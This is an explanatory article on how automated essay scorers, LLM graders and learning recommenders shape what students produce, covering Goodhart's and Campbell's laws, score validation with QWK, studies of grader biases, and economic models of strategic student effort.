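# How AI grading and recommendation shape what students learn to produce

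## What these systems do and why learners adapt to them

Schools, universities and testing companies use software to mark students' essays and short answers, suggest revisions while students write, and choose which exercise, text or course each student sees next. Students and teachers work out what the software rewards and adjust to it. Often this is ordinary learning, as when a student reads that an argument lacks evidence and looks for some. Sometimes a student finds a way to raise the score without learning anything, or neglects whatever the software doesn't cover. Education researchers had studied the same behaviour around paper tests for decades before anyone used a language model to mark an essay, and most of their terms still apply.

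Project Essay Grade (PEG), one of the oldest programs of this kind, scores a student's essay without a teacher reading it. Les Perelman, a writing teacher from MIT and a long-standing critic of machine marking, had built a program called BABEL that generates grammatical nonsense. In an email that Ravitch (2015) published on her blog in *Would You Prefer to Have Your Essay Graded by a Human*, he alleged that students in classrooms with PEG were using BABEL, or something like it, to game the program. As evidence, he cited a passage in the online help from PEG's owner about what counts as a "good faith" essay, which he read as all but an admission. The company could have had other reasons for including that passage, so we can't tell from the email how common the trick was.

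A student with a deadline may be tempted to find out what kind of text gets a high score, because writing better is slow. Grading software makes this easier, since a student can submit ten versions of an essay in an evening and see how the score changes, whereas a teacher reads an essay once and remembers who handed in nonsense last week.

Ellis Page, who created PEG, argued in 1966, at the start of machine marking, that computers would soon grade essays. He also raised an objection himself, asking whether a shrewd student could get a good grade simply by supplying the proxies, the countable features of a text that stood in for the qualities a human reader values.

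### Marking, suggesting, choosing

An automated scorer is a program that marks students' work. Older ones start from a set of essays that people have already scored. The program counts features such as words and subordinate clauses, fits a statistical model that relates those counts to the human scores, and applies the model to new essays. An LLM grader is an automated scorer built on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. It can work without essays scored by people. Given marking instructions and a student's answer, it returns a mark, usually with comments.

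Revision tools propose changes to a draft, from a corrected verb to a whole replacement paragraph. They may not score the draft, which leaves students no score to game. The risk is that students can accept suggestions with little effort and hand in better prose without having learned to write it.

A recommender chooses what the learner gets next. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, trace this idea to the "programmed instruction" of the 1950s to 1970s, when psychologists laid out sequences of topics with tests that guided, and sometimes determined, what came next. Benjamin Bloom's "mastery learning" of 1968 put a test at the end of each unit, with a pass mark to identify students who were ready for the next one. Learners adapt to a recommender without trying, because they mostly practise what it gives them. They can also adapt on purpose, for example by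 getting a few answers wrong once they discover that this brings easier exercises.

### Construct, proxy and the other basic terms

The construct is the ability a test or grade is meant to measure, such as arguing well in writing. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for it. Daniel Koretz (2011), in *Measuring Up*, uses a vocabulary test to show why proxies are unavoidable. Suppose someone has to choose among many applicants, partly by the strength of their vocabularies. The typical adolescent knows far too many words to test, so the test uses a small sample. The whole vocabulary is the construct and the score on the sample is the proxy. This works reasonably well until applicants get the list of tested words and learn them. The score then reveals almost nothing about the rest of their vocabularies.

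A rubric is a written list of criteria and score levels used for marking. It might give up to four points each for thesis, evidence, organisation and grammar. It reflects the skill being assessed more closely than a word count does, but it is still a proxy, because two irrelevant sources will satisfy a criterion that asks for two sources.

*Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) uses "validity" to mean the extent to which the conclusions people draw from scores are warranted. One score can therefore support both a valid inference and an invalid one. If a scorer responds mainly to grammar and length, a teacher may be right to treat its mark on a history essay as a sign of fluent English, but probably not as a sign of knowing history. In *Essays get the electronic red pen*, a 1999 Christian Science Monitor report on essay-marking software,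 a Stanford professor made a complaint about validity, objecting to a system that could not tell "the cat ate the thumbtack" from "the thumbtack ate the cat".

Reliability means that the same essay would get the same mark from another marker or on another day. Trained human raters are only moderately reliable. In published comparisons, they gave an essay exactly the same score between 53% and 81% of the time, though their scores were nearly always within one point of each other. A program that counts words would be far more consistent, since it returns the same count every time, but it would be nearly useless for judging argument. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise consistency without having shown that its scores are valid.

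Gaming is raising a score without using or building the ability the test is meant to measure. Examples include pasting in nonsense and swapping short words for long ones the writer doesn't understand. Washback is the effect of a test on how people teach and study for it, which can help or harm learning. A new speaking exam may lead a French class to practice speaking, while a state test that asks for one kind of five-paragraph essay may lead a class to write nothing else all spring.

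### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

An economist and a psychologist, working separately in the 1970s, described what happens to a good proxy once something depends on it.

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a blog on central banking, the economist Charles Goodhart describes how the law originated. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each picked the measure of money that had most steadily tracked national income, and hence inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. He writes that he meant this as a throwaway joke, based on limited observation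 and no deeper analysis. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 essay *'Improving ratings'* dealt with audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) explains that the regularity can be genuine, rather than a fluke in the data, but that it depends on the institutions in force when the data were collected. For example, among students who don't know that length counts, longer essays may well be better on average, because students with more to say write more. Once students know, weak writers pad their essays and the link between length and quality weakens. This matters to anyone buying a scoring system, because a validation study on essays from students who had never encountered the system describes conditions that end soon after it goes live. Ho and Polikoff,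 crediting earlier work by Koretz, make the general point about tests that validity evidence from low-stakes conditions is not enough to support high-stakes use.

According to a law proposed by Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about how governments evaluate social programmes, the more people use a number for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, private contractors in Texarkana brought teaching machines into schools to help struggling children. Their pay depended on each pupil's gains on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. They replied that raising scores on that test was exactly what they had been contracted to do.

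Goodhart's law describes a measure that stops predicting what it used to predict. Campbell's law adds damage to the activity being measured. For an essay scorer, the first would mean that length no longer separates strong writers from weak ones, and the second would mean that students now write worse because lessons in padding have replaced lessons in arguing. Either can happen without the other. If students add a paragraph of filler to the essay they would have written anyway, the score becomes less accurate but their writing skills don't suffer. If a school drops poetry because no software marks it, scores on argumentative essays may stay accurate while pupils get a narrower education.

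Neither Campbell nor Goodhart offered a way to work out how far or how fast a measure will decay, and Campbell called his own evidence predominantly anecdotal. Strathern's wording is too strong if taken literally, since many measures get worse under pressure without becoming worthless. Goodhart also observed that an authority that has set a target often wants to show success, and so may go easy on manipulation when it sees some. A school district that has paid for a scoring system and can point to rising scores is in much the same position.

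### Seven ways of preparing for a test

Test designers knew about the problem before either law had a name. Koretz quotes E. F. Lindquist, a founder of American standardised testing, who warned in 1951, when stakes were very low, that the behaviour a widely used test measures "tends in itself to become the real objective of instruction". The problem can also arise without formal penalties. The first study to document score inflation, in 1991, took place in a district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but did not face the kind of sanctions that later became common. Saying that a test is "only for practice" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

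People respond to such pressure in many ways. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classifies these responses into seven kinds of preparation. The examples here are set in a hypothetical class whose essays go to an automated scorer.

| Kind of preparation | What it might look like | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Working more effectively | The teacher finds a better way to teach counter-arguments | Builds the ability, and the score follows |
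| Teaching more | The school adds a weekly writing lesson | Builds the ability, and the score follows |
| Working harder | Students write and revise more drafts | Builds the ability, up to the point of exhaustion |
| Reallocation | Lesson time moves from debating to grammar | Depends on what the class gives up |
| Alignment | The school rewrites its syllabus to match the rubric | Depends on what the rubric leaves out |
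| Coaching | Students learn to start paragraphs with "furthermore" because scores go up | Mostly raises only the score |
| Cheating | A student hands in someone else's essay | Raises only the score |

In his 2015 paper, Koretz treats alignment as part of reallocation. To explain how reallocation can produce either real gains or inflated scores, he divides a test into "performance elements", each with two weights. The test weight is how strongly the score responds to that element, and the inference weight is how much the element matters to the conclusion someone wants to draw.

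Suppose a writing course has three elements: grammar, structure and use of evidence. The scorer gives grammar and structure half the weight each and evidence none. The teacher cares most about evidence, so real ability is one quarter grammar, one quarter structure and one half evidence. A student starts at 60 on all three, so both the score and the real ability are 60. The student then moves study time into grammar and raises that mark to 80.

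If the time for extra grammar practice came from practising with evidence, and that skill falls to 50, the score becomes 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70. The ability is 0.25 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 60. The score has risen ten points, but the student writes no better than before. If the time came from something useless, such as copying out notes, evidence stays at 60 and the ability rises to 65, half the increase in the score. The extra grammar practice is the same in both cases, so the gain in ability depends on what the student gave up.

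Schools can also reallocate time between subjects. If a school moves an hour from music to reading, the rise in reading scores can reflect real improvement. Koretz sets this case aside because it does not bias conclusions about reading, but no score records what students lose in music.

Coaching, in Koretz's sense, targets incidental features of the test, such as its format or scoring rules. He cites a test-preparation book that suggested memorising common Pythagorean triples such as 3:4:5, so that students could answer questions about right-angled triangles without understanding the theorem. Coaching is occasionally worthwhile, when a format is so strange that it would otherwise lower the scores of students who know the material. An hour spent getting used to an unfamiliar typing interface probably qualifies.

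There is decent evidence that pressure from a score is not harmful in itself. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 attached consequences to American schools' results on state tests. Ho and Polikoff report one study that found gains of around a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual spread of scores) in elementary mathematics, and a second with similar results. Both used the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a low-stakes national test that schools had little reason to drill for, so coaching alone is unlikely to explain the gains. Other studies found no effect in Louisiana and essentially none in Michigan. High-school exit exams, which put the pressure directly on students, seem to have left achievement unchanged and modestly lowered graduation rates.

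The most telling case they cite is from Texas in the 1990s, where high schools at risk of a "Low Performing" label raised their exam results, and their students went on to complete college at higher rates and earn more at 25. The same policy had a negative effect in higher-performing schools, which the researchers attributed to schools moving weak students into categories exempt from the tests. Most of this evidence concerns pressure on schools and teachers, and a student working alone with a scoring program may behave differently. But it is evidence against assuming that scores with consequences always do harm.

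### Present use, and what to ask

In late 2026 these systems are common. Texas uses an automated scorer on the written answers in its state tests, and Pearson marks its English test for university and visa applicants largely by machine. Adaptive practice programs choose the next exercise in mathematics and language courses, and word processors routinely suggest revisions. LLM graders have also made machine marking easier to adopt. The older scorers needed a stock of hand-marked essays and someone to fit the model, so institutions usually made the decision to use them. Now one teacher with a chatbot and a rubric can set up a grader in an afternoon, and quite possibly nobody will ever check what it rewards.

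Whoever chooses, runs or judges such a system has these questions to answer, and it is best to take them in order:

1. What does the score actually reward, whatever the rubric lists?
2. Given that, where will learners put their effort, and what will they neglect?
3. Can a bad answer written on purpose get a good mark?
4. What do learners do once the scorer is live and the marks count?
5. When scores rise, has the ability risen with them?
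6. What do automated feedback and suggestions do to students' writing, including the writing they later do without help?
7. Towards which tasks, texts and courses does a recommender steer learners?
8. Has the range of subjects and kinds of work become narrower?
9. If something has gone wrong, is it better to change the system, the stakes or the human review?

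## Find out what the score rewards

A school that buys an automated scorer usually gets a rubric and a figure for how often the scorer's marks match those of human markers. A teacher can't tell from either what a student would have to change to get a higher mark. That depends on how the program produces its marks, which differs greatly among the kinds now in use.

### From essay to mark

Ellis Page's 1966 program measured 32 countable properties of an essay, multiplied each by a weight and added up the results. He chose the weights by regression, a statistical method that finds the weights whose totals come closest to marks people have already given. According to Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020), in *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, the program's marks for 276 high-school essays correlated at 0.65 with the average human mark, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Page called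 the properties he measured "proxes" and the qualities they stood in for "trins". He settled for proxes because he thought nobody understood how people judge essays well enough to program it. To assess word choice, for example, he measured how common each word was, on the theory that a writer who knows many rare words is more likely to pick the right one.

ETS, the American testing organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams, uses a more refined program of this type called e-rater. It measures features such as grammar, mechanics, organisation and word choice. Hao (2026), a director of research at ETS, concedes in *AI-assisted Writing* that such features are often only indirect signs of good work when a task is mainly about reasoning.

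Developers train a neural network without a list of features. They give it essays that people have marked, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its output comes close to the human marks. Nobody decides what the network should measure, and it is hard to find out afterwards.

Rangel and Davalos (2026) tested 22 language models as graders in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, giving each the same prompt and no marked essays. The prompt told the model to act as an expert rater and use only the rubric, then gave the rubric's description of each score from 1 to 6 and the student's essay. The model had to return a whole number and one sentence of explanation. A language model generates text by computing how probable each possible next piece is, and the mark is a digit generated this way. Rubric descriptions are short, so much of what separates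 a 3 from a 4 has to come from the text the model saw in training. The explanation is generated the same way as the mark, and it can sound reasonable without describing what produced the mark. At list prices, the models with published weights cost only between 12 cents and $7.20 per thousand essays.

In comparative judgement, a judge, human or machine, looks at two scripts and picks the better one, without giving either a mark. *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, a guide from No More Marking, a British company that has used the method on nearly three million pieces of writing, traces the idea to the American psychometrician Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. In a common version of the model, each script has an unknown quality value, and the chance that a judge picks script A over script B is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two values. The chance is 50% if the values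 are equal, 73% if A's is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher. After many decisions, a program finds the values that make the whole set of decisions most likely.

In a 2026 pilot with 14 secondary schools, No More Marking turned those values into marks in three steps. It first spread each school's scripts from 0 to 40, so the best script got 40 however good it was. Then it compared a fifth of each school's scripts with scripts from other schools to put all the schools on one scale. Finally, it shifted that scale to fit marks teachers had given a sample of scripts under the official mark scheme.

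When a language model compares two scripts, their order can affect its decision. In January 2025 No More Marking had a model make 398 comparisons among 48 stories by ten-year-olds, then repeated them with the order reversed. The reversal changed 23% of the decisions. Human judges chose the left-hand script 51% of the time in the company's records of 37 million decisions. The model dated from 2024 and newer ones may well do better, but the test is easy to repeat.

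### Agreement with human markers

Developers usually validate a scorer by comparing its marks with those of human markers on the same essays. Suppose a scorer gives 1 + 0.008 × the number of words, and nothing else counts. A teacher marks the same six essays out of 6:

| Essay | Words | Scorer's mark | Teacher's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 125 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 250 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 250 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 375 | 4 | 4 |
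| E | 500 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 625 | 6 | 5 |

The two marks are identical for four essays out of six and never more than a point apart. The usual summary is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for agreement by luck and penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the two marks for the same essay) / (average squared gap if the marks were paired at random)

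The average squared gap here is 2/6, or 0.33. Pairing every scorer mark with every teacher mark gives an average squared gap of 2.94. QWK is 1 − 0.33/2.94 = 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Rangel and Davalos use 0.70 as the minimum for scoring real students, so this word counter would pass.

Now the student who wrote essay B adds 125 words of filler, bringing it to 375 words. The essay is no better, but its mark rises from 3 to 4. The QWK of 0.89 did not reveal this problem because the longer essays in this class were also the better ones.

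Rangel and Davalos tested how well length predicts human scores on 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a public collection of argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. They used 100 scored essays to work out which lengths corresponded to which scores, then marked the rest by length alone. This reached a QWK of 0.688, while the best of 18 models with published weights, marking from the rubric, reached 0.604. When the models could also learn from 100 marked essays, the three best together reached only 0.621. Two human raters agree with each other at 0.745 on these essays, and neural networks trained on the collection reach 0.78 to 0.80. Rangel and Davalos recommend length only as a baseline to report, so that buyers can see how much of a scorer's agreement goes beyond what a word count would achieve.

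Agreement within one point sounds better but is a much weaker measure. The 18 models came within a point of the human score for 82% to 95% of essays. But 85% of the human scores in the sample were 2, 3 or 4, so a program that gave every essay a 3 would also have been within a point 85% of the time, with a QWK of zero.

Some newer proprietary models do better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 in the same test, about the level of agreement between two human raters. That result comes from only 50 essays, though, and the margin of error runs from 0.59 to 0.85. Even a more precise figure wouldn't show why the marks agree.

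### Looking inside the scorer

With a weighted-feature program, one can read the weights. In the invented scorer, the weight of 0.008 per word shows that length raises the score. Real programs are harder to interpret because their features overlap. If essays with more words also have more paragraphs, regression can split the credit between the two almost arbitrarily, so a small weight on length doesn't prove that length is unimportant. Still, a testing company can say how much each feature added to a given student's score, which is one reason such programs have lasted in high-stakes exams.

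For other kinds of scorer, comparing their marks with human marks criterion by criterion is an easy first step. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) compared five AI systems with expert markers of university essays. DeepSeek v2 showed little overall bias, yet its marks had almost no correlation with the human ones. This can happen because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If two essays deserve 50 and 70 and the scorer gives them 70 and 50, the average is still right. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026) also reports AI marks that were broadly similar to human marks overall but differed greatly on individual criteria and essays.

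Teachers who rescore a few essays can often say what the program missed. In *Automated Essay Scoring in Middle School Writing*, Greene Nolan and Vang (2023) asked 16 teachers to each rescore ten essays that a program had already marked on claim, evidence, organisation and language. The program tended to give a 3 out of 4 where the teachers gave a 2. The teachers said they looked for voice and for whether the essay made sense as a whole, while the program worked line by line.

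Controlled edits come closer to showing what the score rewards. The tester changes one thing in an essay and has the program score both versions, so any difference in the mark comes from the edit. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with two models, a Llama and a Qwen. Rewriting an essay in informal language lowered its score by 1.90 points out of 10 with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen. Grammar errors lowered it by much less, 0.60 and 0.30. Similar edits to mathematics and programming answers made almost no difference. Whether 1.90 points is too much depends on the rubric. If the rubric gives formal style one point in ten, Llama deducts nearly twice that, and students would do well to fix their tone before their argument.

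An edit can easily change more than one thing. Shortening an essay usually removes some content, and simpler vocabulary can make a claim vaguer. It helps to have someone who doesn't know what the edit was compare the two versions and describe what changed.

Researchers can also study a model's internals. While a language model processes an essay, its state at each stage is a long list of numbers, called activations. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) examines these in 25 base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The essays came from BESTEP, an English test for Taiwanese college students with six marking criteria: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, relevance to the task, and relevance of the argument. The paper investigates whether a model that marks with such a rubric has anything inside it that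 corresponds to the separate criteria.

Huang and colleagues first tried to predict the human score from the activations alone, using 75 marked responses. This worked in all 25 models for the longest task, in 22 for the middle one, and in only 9 for the short answers. They then used another model to damage 26 strong responses on one criterion at a time, for instance by adding grammar errors and changing nothing else. Two trained raters correctly identified the intended fault in all 104 damaged versions. For each criterion, the average difference in activations between the good and damaged versions gives a "direction", a pattern of change in the activations. In the two longer tasks, the directions for different criteria were partly distinct, so the models represented grammar and cohesion, for example, somewhat differently.

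Finally, Huang and colleagues added a criterion's direction to the model's activations while it was scoring a damaged essay. If the criteria worked as separate controls, adding the grammar direction to an essay with broken grammar should raise its score more than adding the vocabulary direction. Five of the six directions raised the score, by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average, but the matching direction beat a mismatched one by only 0.0074 points, about 2% of the effect. The figure was also about 2% among the seven models whose marks agreed best with human raters. The spelling and punctuation direction raised scores the most overall, and the direction for relevance of the argument had no detectable effect.

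A grader that gives six marks for six criteria may therefore be giving roughly the same overall impression six times. It is uncertain how far this applies to the graders that schools use. The models were small by current standards (at most about 10 billion parameters), their marks agreed only modestly with human ones, and commercial graders normally run on models that have had further training. Human markers also let their overall impression of an essay affect their marks on separate criteria, known as the halo effect, so the models may just be reproducing what people do. But before telling a student to "work on cohesion" because of a low cohesion mark, a teacher should check with a few edited essays that the mark changes when cohesion does.

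### Length, polish and machine-written prose

LLM graders seem to reward length less than people do on American school essays, despite the padding example. Rangel and Davalos found a correlation of 0.73 between length and human scores, and a median correlation of 0.42 between length and the models' scores. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska found similar correlations on the same collection, 0.71 for human scores and 0.47 for Llama-3.1-70B's. On a second collection, ELLIPSE, the model's scores correlated with length somewhat more strongly than the raters' did.

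OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report from a Cambridge-led project, compared the official marks for British university psychology essays with marks from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The project used 761 essays from three universities, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, and tried many prompts, keeping the best for each model. The AI marks rose slightly with essay length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and the use of connecting words, while the human marks were almost unrelated to any of the four.

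These results are compatible if the models give length roughly the same weight everywhere while human raters differ. Raters of American school essays apparently give a good deal of credit for length, and psychology examiners don't. The same AI grader can therefore seem to give length too little weight in one setting and too much in another, which is a reason not to rely on a validation study done elsewhere.

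Longer answers can also earn higher marks without the grader rewarding length itself. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that, within a single question, longer answers scored higher with all six AI judges it tested, with typical correlations from 0.60 to 0.74. But when it compared whole sets of answers, those from one family of language models averaged around 230 characters and those from another around 520, and their mean scores were nearly equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. Longer answers to a question probably covered more of the rubric's points, and the judges rewarded those points. This applies to short answers graded with a checklist rubric, and none of the writers was padding on purpose. An essay rubric that asks for "well-developed ideas" makes it much easier to mistake length for development.

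LLM graders also avoid extreme marks. In Rangel and Davalos's test, the models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that human raters scored 6, and 2.15 to essays they scored 1. OpRaise found the same pattern in university marks, where work that humans marked 75 typically scored several points lower and work they marked 50 scored several points higher. So a strong student gains little extra credit by going from very good to excellent, even if the rubric offers more.

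Evidence on AI judges in comparative judgement comes mostly from No More Marking, which sells the service. In *The black box of AI assessment* (2026), the company's Christodoulou and Wheadon report that its AI judges agree with human judges on 82% to 83% of comparisons of creative writing, against about 85% between two humans. In No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects*, schools that chose AI judges for a Year 3 assessment had the same average score as schools that chose human judges, 493, with a narrower spread under AI (39 against 46). Most of the big disagreements came from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. These results are reassuring about agreement but show less about what the judges respond to. Older children write better and also write more, so a word counter would probably reproduce much of the expected improvement with age. Christodoulou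 and Wheadon raise the same worry about length. The company also says it plans to have its AI list the typical features of the best and weakest scripts after judging. The list would be a useful source of hypotheses, but confirming them would require having the AI judge edited scripts.

Machine-written prose does well with automated scorers. When ETS ran AI-generated GRE essays through e-rater, the program scored them higher than trained human raters did. Hao attributes this to e-rater having learned its weights from human essays, in which polished language usually goes along with good reasoning. AI essays are polished whether or not they are well reasoned. LLM graders appear to share the tendency. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that they rate GPT-written text more favourably than human-written text.

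Some of this may come from rubrics, even when people do the marking. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analyses the marks that three readers, all undergraduates in Korean language and literature, gave to 30 Korean argumentative essays, six by students and 24 by four language models. On a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria, the LLM essays averaged 71.79 and the student essays 53.44. Two criteria, correct spelling and a suitably formal register, accounted for 8.19 points, or 44.7%, of the 18.35-point gap. Every LLM essay got full marks for spelling from every reader. The students scored higher on natural Korean phrasing and creativity of content, but the readers agreed poorly with each other on those criteria.

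There were only six student essays, so the size of the gap between them and the LLM essays means little beyond this sample. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning who wrote an earlier batch of essays, and they guessed the author of each essay while marking it. The direction of the gap looks more reliable, since all three readers' marks favoured the LLM essays and other ways of weighting the criteria didn't reverse the result. The rubric's design stands out because it gives 50 of its 100 points to expression, while the Korean national framework it adapts gives 10 of 45. Anyone can work out this share for their own rubric in five minutes, before testing the scorer.

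## Predict where learners will put their effort

A teacher who knows roughly what a score rewards can estimate where students who want a high score will spend their time. Economists developed the basic argument about employees whose jobs include work that nobody can measure, and computer scientists later applied it to grades. The math is mostly simple arithmetic about how much an hour of each activity adds to the score.

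### Rewarding one task among several

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) examined a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by scores to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the money does make teachers work harder. A reward for one task discourages work on every other task, because each hour spent elsewhere is an hour of lost reward.

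Holmstrom and Milgrom's model assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without any reward, and that up to that point they don't much mind how they divide it. Suppose a student happily spends five hours a week on writing, and follows her teacher's suggestion of three hours on evidence and two on grammar. If the school then brings in a scorer that measures only grammar, she moves all five hours to grammar and perhaps adds a sixth. She works harder than before but no longer practises using evidence. If essays without evidence are worthless to the teacher, the teacher was better off with no score. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a building contractor whose work has no value unless he gives some attention to the parts the client can't measure.

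The argument is weaker when the tasks help each other. In the formula, the best reward for the measured task shrinks if doing more of it makes the unmeasured one harder to fit in, and grows if it makes the unmeasured one easier. A vocabulary score in a reading course may be fairly safe to reward, since students who know more words find reading easier.

They also point out that an employer can encourage an unmeasured task by reducing the reward for competing tasks, or by separating the tasks. In their example, different teachers cover basic skills and higher-level thinking at different times of day. This would protect lesson time, but a student with homework from both teachers still has to divide one evening between them.

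### A model of the classroom

In that argument the measured task is at least honest work. Students can also raise a mark by cheating, and Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, built a model that includes this. A student has a fixed number of hours, the effort budget, to divide among actions. In their classroom example the actions are studying, cheating on the test and copying homework answers from the internet. The teacher can't observe the hours. She observes only "features", which here are the test mark and the homework mark. Hours turn into marks like this:

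test mark = f(s₁ × hours of study + c₁ × hours of cheating)

homework mark = g(s₂ × hours of study + c₂ × hours of copying)

An hour of study contributes s₁ to the test and s₂ to the homework, and an hour of cheating contributes c₁ and c₂. The functions f and g always rise, but they can flatten out, so the last ten marks may take more work than the first ten. The teacher announces a rule that turns the two marks into a grade. The rule only has to be "monotone", meaning that better marks never lead to a worse grade. The student then divides the hours to get the best grade possible.

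The teacher wants a rule under which the best plan is to spend every hour studying. To see when one exists, take away an hour of study and ask what it would cost to hide the loss. Keeping the test mark where it was takes s₁/c₁ hours of cheating, and keeping the homework mark takes s₂/c₂ hours of copying. If those add up to less than an hour, the student has the same marks and some time left over, which can go into more cheating. The grade depends only on the marks, so no rule can prevent this. Study can therefore be the best plan only if

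s₁/c₁ + s₂/c₂ ≥ 1

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this condition is also sufficient. Whenever it holds, the teacher can weight the test and the homework so that studying is the best plan, or tied for best.

Suppose an hour of study adds 0.6 to the test and 0.7 to homework, an hour of cheating adds 1 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 1 to homework. (These rates are invented, and each extra hour adds the same amount.) Matching an hour of study would take 0.6 hours of cheating and 0.7 hours of copying, or 1.3 hours in total. With the right weights on the test and homework, study should therefore add more to the grade per hour than either cheating or copying. The table shows what an hour of each activity adds to the grade.

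| Weight on the test | Study | Cheating | Copying | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Copy |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Study |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Cheat |

Study is the best plan when the test weight is between about 0.33 and 0.64. Cheating raises the test mark faster than study does, and copying raises the homework mark faster, but an hour of study counts towards both marks.

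If copying becomes three times as productive, perhaps because a chatbot does the homework, the sum falls to 0.6/1 + 0.7/3 = 0.83. The student can then replace an hour of study with 36 minutes of cheating and 14 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and save ten minutes. No test weight can now discourage both, because it would have to be below 0.64 to discourage cheating and above 0.79 to discourage copying.

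The teacher can still change the rates. If closer supervision makes cheating a quarter less productive, the sum rises to 0.6/0.75 + 0.7/3 = 1.03, and a test weight of 0.8 again makes study the best choice, but only narrowly, at 0.62 an hour compared with 0.60 each for cheating and copying.

### Why complicated grading rules don't help

Kleinberg and Raghavan's main theorem shows that if any monotone rule makes a given division of hours the student's best plan, then some weighted average of the marks does too. So a teacher can't use a cap on homework marks, a bonus for doing well on both parts, or a minimum test mark to encourage a division of hours that no weighting could.

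The proof uses a quantity called substitutability, the fewest hours a student needs, on any mix of activities, to raise every mark as much as one hour of the desired activity would. It can't be more than 1, because the student can always just do the desired activity. If it is below 1, the substitution argument shows that no monotone rule can get the student to choose the desired activity. If it equals 1, duality, a standard result about linear optimisation problems, gives a set of weights under which nothing earns more per hour than the desired activity. The student's total hours and the flattening of the marks affect which weights work, but not whether any do.

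The theorem covers rules that produce a graded result. The paper leaves open what kind of rule is best when the outcome is only pass or fail.

For an essay scorer, the most important question is probably whether one trick can raise all the marks at once. Study was the better choice in the classroom because each shortcut raised only one mark. If pasting in polished, memorised paragraphs adds 1 an hour to both marks, 42 minutes of pasting replaces an hour of study, whatever the weights. Huang and colleagues found small models whose marks for grammar, cohesion and argument all followed one overall impression. An LLM grader like that is vulnerable to this trick. Adding criteria to its rubric doesn't make study the better choice, because the trick raises those marks too.

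The same mathematics can rule out a mix of activities even when a teacher can get students to do each one alone. Kleinberg and Raghavan construct an example, given here with school labels added. An hour of planning practice adds 3 to a structure mark, an hour of reading adds 3 to a vocabulary mark, and an hour of memorising model essays adds 2 to both. A teacher can get students to practise planning by grading only structure, or to read by grading only vocabulary. No rule will get them to do both, because half an hour of each adds 1.5 to each mark, and students can gain the same marks from 45 minutes of memorising. Grading structure one month and vocabulary the next works unless students remember in the second month what they memorised in the first.

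### When marks come round again

Most courses grade students more than once, and what students learn in September is still useful in December. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) extends the classroom model to several rounds in which knowledge carries over and cheating doesn't. It also makes the teacher's task much harder, because an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 to a mark while an hour of study adds only 1 to each mark. In a single round the sum is 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67, so no rule can get the student to study.

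With three rounds and equal weights on test and homework, an hour of study in the first round adds 1 to the grade in each round, for a total of 3, while an hour of cheating adds 1.5 once. In the second round, study adds a total of 2 and cheating still adds 1.5. In the last round, study adds only 1 because there are no later rounds in which to use the knowledge, so cheating adds more. The student therefore studies for two rounds and cheats in the third, which is a reason to supervise the last assessment most closely.

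Even if only a tenth of each hour's learning carried over, the student would still study as long as at least five more rounds remained. Harris and colleagues find that if any learning carries over, a long enough course can always make study worthwhile. They also prove that weighted averages are still as good as any monotone rule, provided the teacher can change the weights from round to round.

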